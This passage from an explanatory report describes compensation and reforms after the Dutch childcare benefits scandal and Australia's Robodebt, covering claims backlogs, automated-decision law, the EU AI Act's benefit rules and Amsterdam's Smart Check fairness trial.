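Under the second settlement, someone who was close to a person who died can claim compensation if an averaged debt "materially contributed" to the death and the death contributed to the claimant's psychiatric illness. The administrator, the law firm Gordon Legal, will decide these claims on the balance of probabilities, so it may make findings about individual deaths.

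### The Dutch payment of €30,000

The Dutch government promised in late 2020 to pay every affected parent at least €30,000, an arrangement known as the *Catshuisregeling* after the prime minister's official residence. Officials first did a quick check for signs that a parent was a victim, and paid the €30,000 if they found any. They then carried out a full individual assessment, which included talking to the parent. The parent received the difference if this produced a higher amount, and kept the €30,000 if it produced a lower one.

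About 69,600 parents had registered by the end of 2025, according to the Ministerie van Financiën (2026). By then, officials had assessed all of them and recognised 43,753, or roughly 63 per cent, as victims. Recognised parents had received an average of €40,400, according to a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament.

About 60 per cent of recognised parents received exactly €30,000, the flat minimum, according to government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. If that share is right, the others received an average of about €56,000. The minimum is generous to a parent who had to repay €1,500 and got it back a few months later, but a parent who lost a house would need far more.

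The Dutch compensation operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government had budgeted €11.3 billion in total. Payments to 43,753 parents averaged €40,400 per parent and came to less than €1.8 billion. Much of the remaining spending went on paying off parents' other debts, support from municipalities, payments to children and former partners, and running the operation.

The original recoveries were tiny by comparison. The Benefits office reclaimed about €15 million a year by setting the benefit to zero for some 2,800 parents annually. That figure excludes money the office took from some victims in other ways, but it gives a rough idea of how much more it cost to repair the harm than it would have cost to leave the families alone.

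### Why the Dutch recovery is taking so long

Parents whose losses exceeded their compensation can claim for extra damage, such as lost income or the forced sale of a home. By 1 June 2026 more than 20,000 had done so, and the government expected about 26,000 to do so eventually, according to a July 2026 letter from the Ministerie van Financiën. Sandra Palmen, the junior minister then in charge of the recovery, wrote the letter. In 2017 she had advised the Benefits office to compensate the CAF 11 parents.

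A committee originally assessed these claims one by one. At its pace, the remaining claims would have taken at least another ten to twenty years. The government therefore moved parents to two faster routes that use standard amounts for particular kinds of damage. One is an online service called MijnHerstel ("my recovery"). The other is SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which works out the damage from the parent's own account.

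Parents preferred to talk to someone, and four out of five chose SGH, even though it took about three months to make an offer and MijnHerstel could make one after about a month, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). In September 2026, SGH was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027. By October, the government was expected to miss that target, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). Palmen told parliament that a year's delay would cost about €200 million, but she did not want to postpone the deadline.

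Parents could not force the government to move faster either. Under Dutch law, a court can order an authority that misses a deadline to pay a penalty until it decides. The Council of State ruled on 3 June 2026 that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive in the recovery operation. Palmen accepted that the system could not cope with the number of claims and had broken the law as a result. In October the government sent parliament a bill setting out steps and deadlines for the help parents get from municipalities (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

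Raising the debts required much less information than remedying them does. In the Dutch CAF 11 case, officials needed only a list of an agency's clients to write to about 300 families, and they could cancel a year's benefit over one missing invoice. Years later, an assessor calculating the damage has to find out whether a family that lost its home would have lost it without the debt. Australia moved quickly while it was only returning money, but its individual assessments for harm, which require similar evidence, are also taking years.

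The burden of proof has also partly returned to parents. Those who want their actual losses calculated, because the standard amounts are too low, must show how large each loss was and that the benefit recovery plausibly caused it. The standard routes don't normally require this, except for small repayments. Officials do not assume that repaying less than €2,000 a year for one or two years caused extra damage, according to a March 2026 letter to the Tweede Kamer.

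### Did the government compensate too many parents?

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. If the figure is right, almost half of the recognised parents should not have qualified. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises NRC's evidence, which came from internal documents and seven people closely involved in the assessments. They said that senior officials and politicians had ignored warnings, and that the extra cases had delayed help for real victims.

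The dispute is mostly about cases in which the Benefits office stopped a parent's benefit after the parent failed to respond to a request for documents. Years later, the office often could not show that it had sent the request. Assessors could then conclude that it had stopped the benefit without looking at the parent's case, and this was one of the criteria for recognising someone as a victim. Records of letters sent exist for some of these cases, and critics argue that assessors should have used them.

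Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete. In her view, a mailing record shows that a standard letter went out, but not whether the parent received it or what they did next. She also said officials often had several reasons for recognising a parent, so the files could not show how many parents qualified only because of a missing letter. Finding out would require repeating the assessments, which she refused to do.

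Her argument is a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 20,000, but it is a weaker reply to the general complaint, because it also means the ministry cannot show that the number is small. Someone has to bear the risk of missing records. In 2014 the office made parents bear it, and under the recovery scheme the state does. The second arrangement is fairer, given who was supposed to keep the records, although it has been expensive.

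### Children taken into care

EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that courts have placed more than 3,500 children of affected parents in care since 2005, and that an estimated 5 per cent have returned home. It describes two sisters who returned to their parents after more than ten years with a foster family.

These figures show that many affected families had children removed, but not how often the benefit debt was the reason. Courts remove children because of concerns about their safety or development, and a family with a large debt may have had other problems before the debt or because of it. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar families and found no evidence that being a victim had generally made child protection measures more likely. Such a comparison can miss individual families for whom the debt was decisive.

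Parents had hoped that a state commission on child removals would reopen each file. In September 2026 it emerged that the commission was planning only a general assessment. Claudia van Bruggen, the junior justice minister, said she had not made a final decision about individual reviews. Without them, most of these families will not learn whether the debt led to their children's removal.

### Australia's promised law on automated decisions

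The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations specifically about automation. In Recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated government services. It also said that people affected by a decision should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. In Recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

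The government accepted both recommendations in November 2023, but this committed it to little because they only asked it to "consider" action. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for a law with mandatory safeguards and oversight.

A narrower duty, which Parliament added to the Privacy Act in 2024, is due to take effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations, including federal agencies, will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make decisions that could significantly affect people. They must also list the kinds of decisions that programs make alone, and those in which a program does something substantially and directly related to the decision. The government had also agreed to give people a right to ask for meaningful information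 about how such decisions are made, but the 2024 amendments did not include it.

This duty would have done little against Robodebt. Recipients might have learned from a privacy policy that a program used tax data to calculate debts, but the policy would not have had to mention that the program divided a year's pay by 26 when someone did not reply. Publishing the business rules, as Holmes recommended, would have given Terry Carney and Peter Whiteford much more useful material to criticise.

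Other changes deal with the underlying problems more directly, by giving officials much less reason to guess what someone earned in a given fortnight. Most Australian employers now report payroll data to the tax office each time they pay staff, and Centrelink uses this data to pre-fill recipients' income reports. Since December 2020, Centrelink has counted income when a person is paid rather than when they do the work.

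The government was more cautious about debt recovery. It accepted the recommendation to restore the six-year limit on recovering welfare debts only "in principle", and promised to consider options. It rejected Holmes's suggestion that Cabinet documents lose their automatic protection from freedom of information requests. That protection had prevented the public from seeing the 2015 proposal that left out income averaging.

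### The 2025 law on income apportionment

Parliament treated income apportionment very differently. This was Centrelink's old method of spreading the pay on a payslip evenly across the days it covered. Suppose a payslip shows $700 for seven days, with three days in one fortnight and four in the next. Apportionment assigns $300 to the first fortnight and $400 to the second. But if the person worked only on the last two days, they earned all $700 in the second fortnight.

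In 2025 the government had Parliament change the law retrospectively to make Centrelink's past use of apportionment valid. The legislation also set up a scheme to pay affected people up to $600 each, and it raised the limit under which the government could write off small debts to $250, up from $50.

There are practical arguments for this. Apportionment errors are usually small, and some favour the recipient. Recalculating millions of old payments would require payslips that many people no longer have. But the same was true of Robodebt, and there the government cancelled the debts. Welfare groups objected that people who broke the rules had to repay their debts, while the government could change the rules after breaking them itself. This objection has some force even if most of the errors were small.

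### Cancelling payments without using discretion

Another automated system went wrong after Robodebt ended. Australian jobseekers can lose their benefit if they repeatedly fail to meet requirements such as attending appointments. In April 2022 Parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment, so an official had to consider the person's circumstances before cancelling it. But the department's computer system kept cancelling payments automatically.

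The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that 964 people had lost their payments this way between April 2022 and July 2024. Robodebt affected far more people, and this error did not involve made-up incomes. In both cases, though, the software applied a rule that did not match the law. Here the rule had once been correct, but nobody had made sure that the software was updated when the law changed.

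Parliament had tried to prevent a repeat of Robodebt by requiring a human judgement, but this did not help the 964 people because nobody built the requirement into the process.

### Proportional recovery in the Netherlands

The most important Dutch reform came from the Council of State's rulings of October 2019. Under these rulings, the Benefits office can now demand €400 instead of €12,000 from the parents in the earlier example, who could prove payments of €14,500 out of €15,000. In 2020, Parliament added a hardship clause to the general benefits law and gave the office more room to reduce the amounts it recovers.

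Proportional recovery protects families with small gaps in their paperwork without requiring them to ask. A hardship clause helps people in unusual situations, but only if an official notices that the result is unreasonable and is willing to act. If parliament had passed only the hardship clause, and staff had applied it as suspiciously as they once judged intent or gross negligence, many parents would still have lost a year's benefit.

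In 2026 the office expected to pay about €22 billion in benefits to more than six million households, according to the Ministerie van Financiën. It still pays in advance, so some families will still have to repay money when their income or childcare hours change. Under the current rules, the repayment is much less likely to be out of proportion to the mistake.

The Dutch government also opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, where public bodies describe the algorithms they use. An entry typically explains what a system is for, what data it uses and how staff are involved. An accurate entry for the risk classification model might have alerted outsiders to the citizenship indicator years before the data protection authority found it. But public bodies had no general legal duty to take part when the register opened, and officials describe their own systems, so an entry written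 in 2017 might have repeated the tax administration's false claim that year that it did not select on nationality.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as "high-risk" if public authorities use it to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. A public authority that uses one must assess its effect on fundamental rights and register its use in an EU database.

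These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU's governments and the European Parliament agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. The Act gives public authorities until August 2030 for systems they were already using.

The Dutch risk model would probably fall under these rules because it learned from examples and influenced decisions about benefits. The requirement to document training would have changed practice, since the data protection authority could not reconstruct how staff had trained the model before 2016. An honest assessment of fundamental rights should have identified the citizenship indicator.

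Robodebt's software would probably not count as AI under the Act, which excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, such as dividing a year's pay by 26. Under European law, a recipient would have had to rely on data protection rules and ordinary administrative law. The Act also does not cover the all-or-nothing rule when caseworkers apply it by hand. The most detailed new law on automated benefits would therefore cover the part of the two scandals that did comparatively little damage, but not the two rules that produced most of the debts.

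### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to build a welfare model that avoided the mistakes of the childcare benefits scandal. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw described the trial in June 2025, after the city gave them access to the model and its test results.

The system, called Smart Check, scored applications for social assistance to decide which ones needed further investigation. Its developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. They used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit applications, and left out nationality, gender and age. They chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic contributes to a score. Amsterdam consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, and the council opposed the project.

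The developers tested for bias by comparing how often the model wrongly flagged people from different groups. The first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. It did not use nationality, but other characteristics can reveal some of the same information, as the age of a citizen service number did in the childcare model. The developers then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, which largely removed the difference in tests.

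In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. The city ended the project that November.

The reversal probably happened partly because the new applicants differed from the people in the old files. Reweighting corrects a difference in the training data, so the correction can be too strong or wrong for a different group of people. Chance may also have contributed, since the 1,600 applications included fairly few wrongly flagged people in each group.

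A larger trial would still have left the city to choose between different kinds of fairness. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 40 in the first group need investigating, compared with 20 in the second. A model flags half of the applicants who need investigating and 10 per cent of those who don't. In the first group it flags 26 people, 6 of them wrongly (23 per cent). In the second it flags 18, 8 of them wrongly (44 per cent). The model is fair by Amsterdam's measure, because it wrongly flags the same share of applicants who don't need investigating in both groups. But a flagged applicant in the second group is almost twice as likely to be investigated needlessly.

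Amsterdam could compare its model with its own caseworkers, and it had decided beforehand that the model should find more problems with fewer investigations and no unfair bias. The Benefits office had run its model for more than six years before it properly examined who was being selected. Amsterdam found out who its model was selecting within months and went back to letting caseworkers choose. Caseworkers can also be biased, and their reasons can't be inspected the way the model's list of 15 characteristics could.
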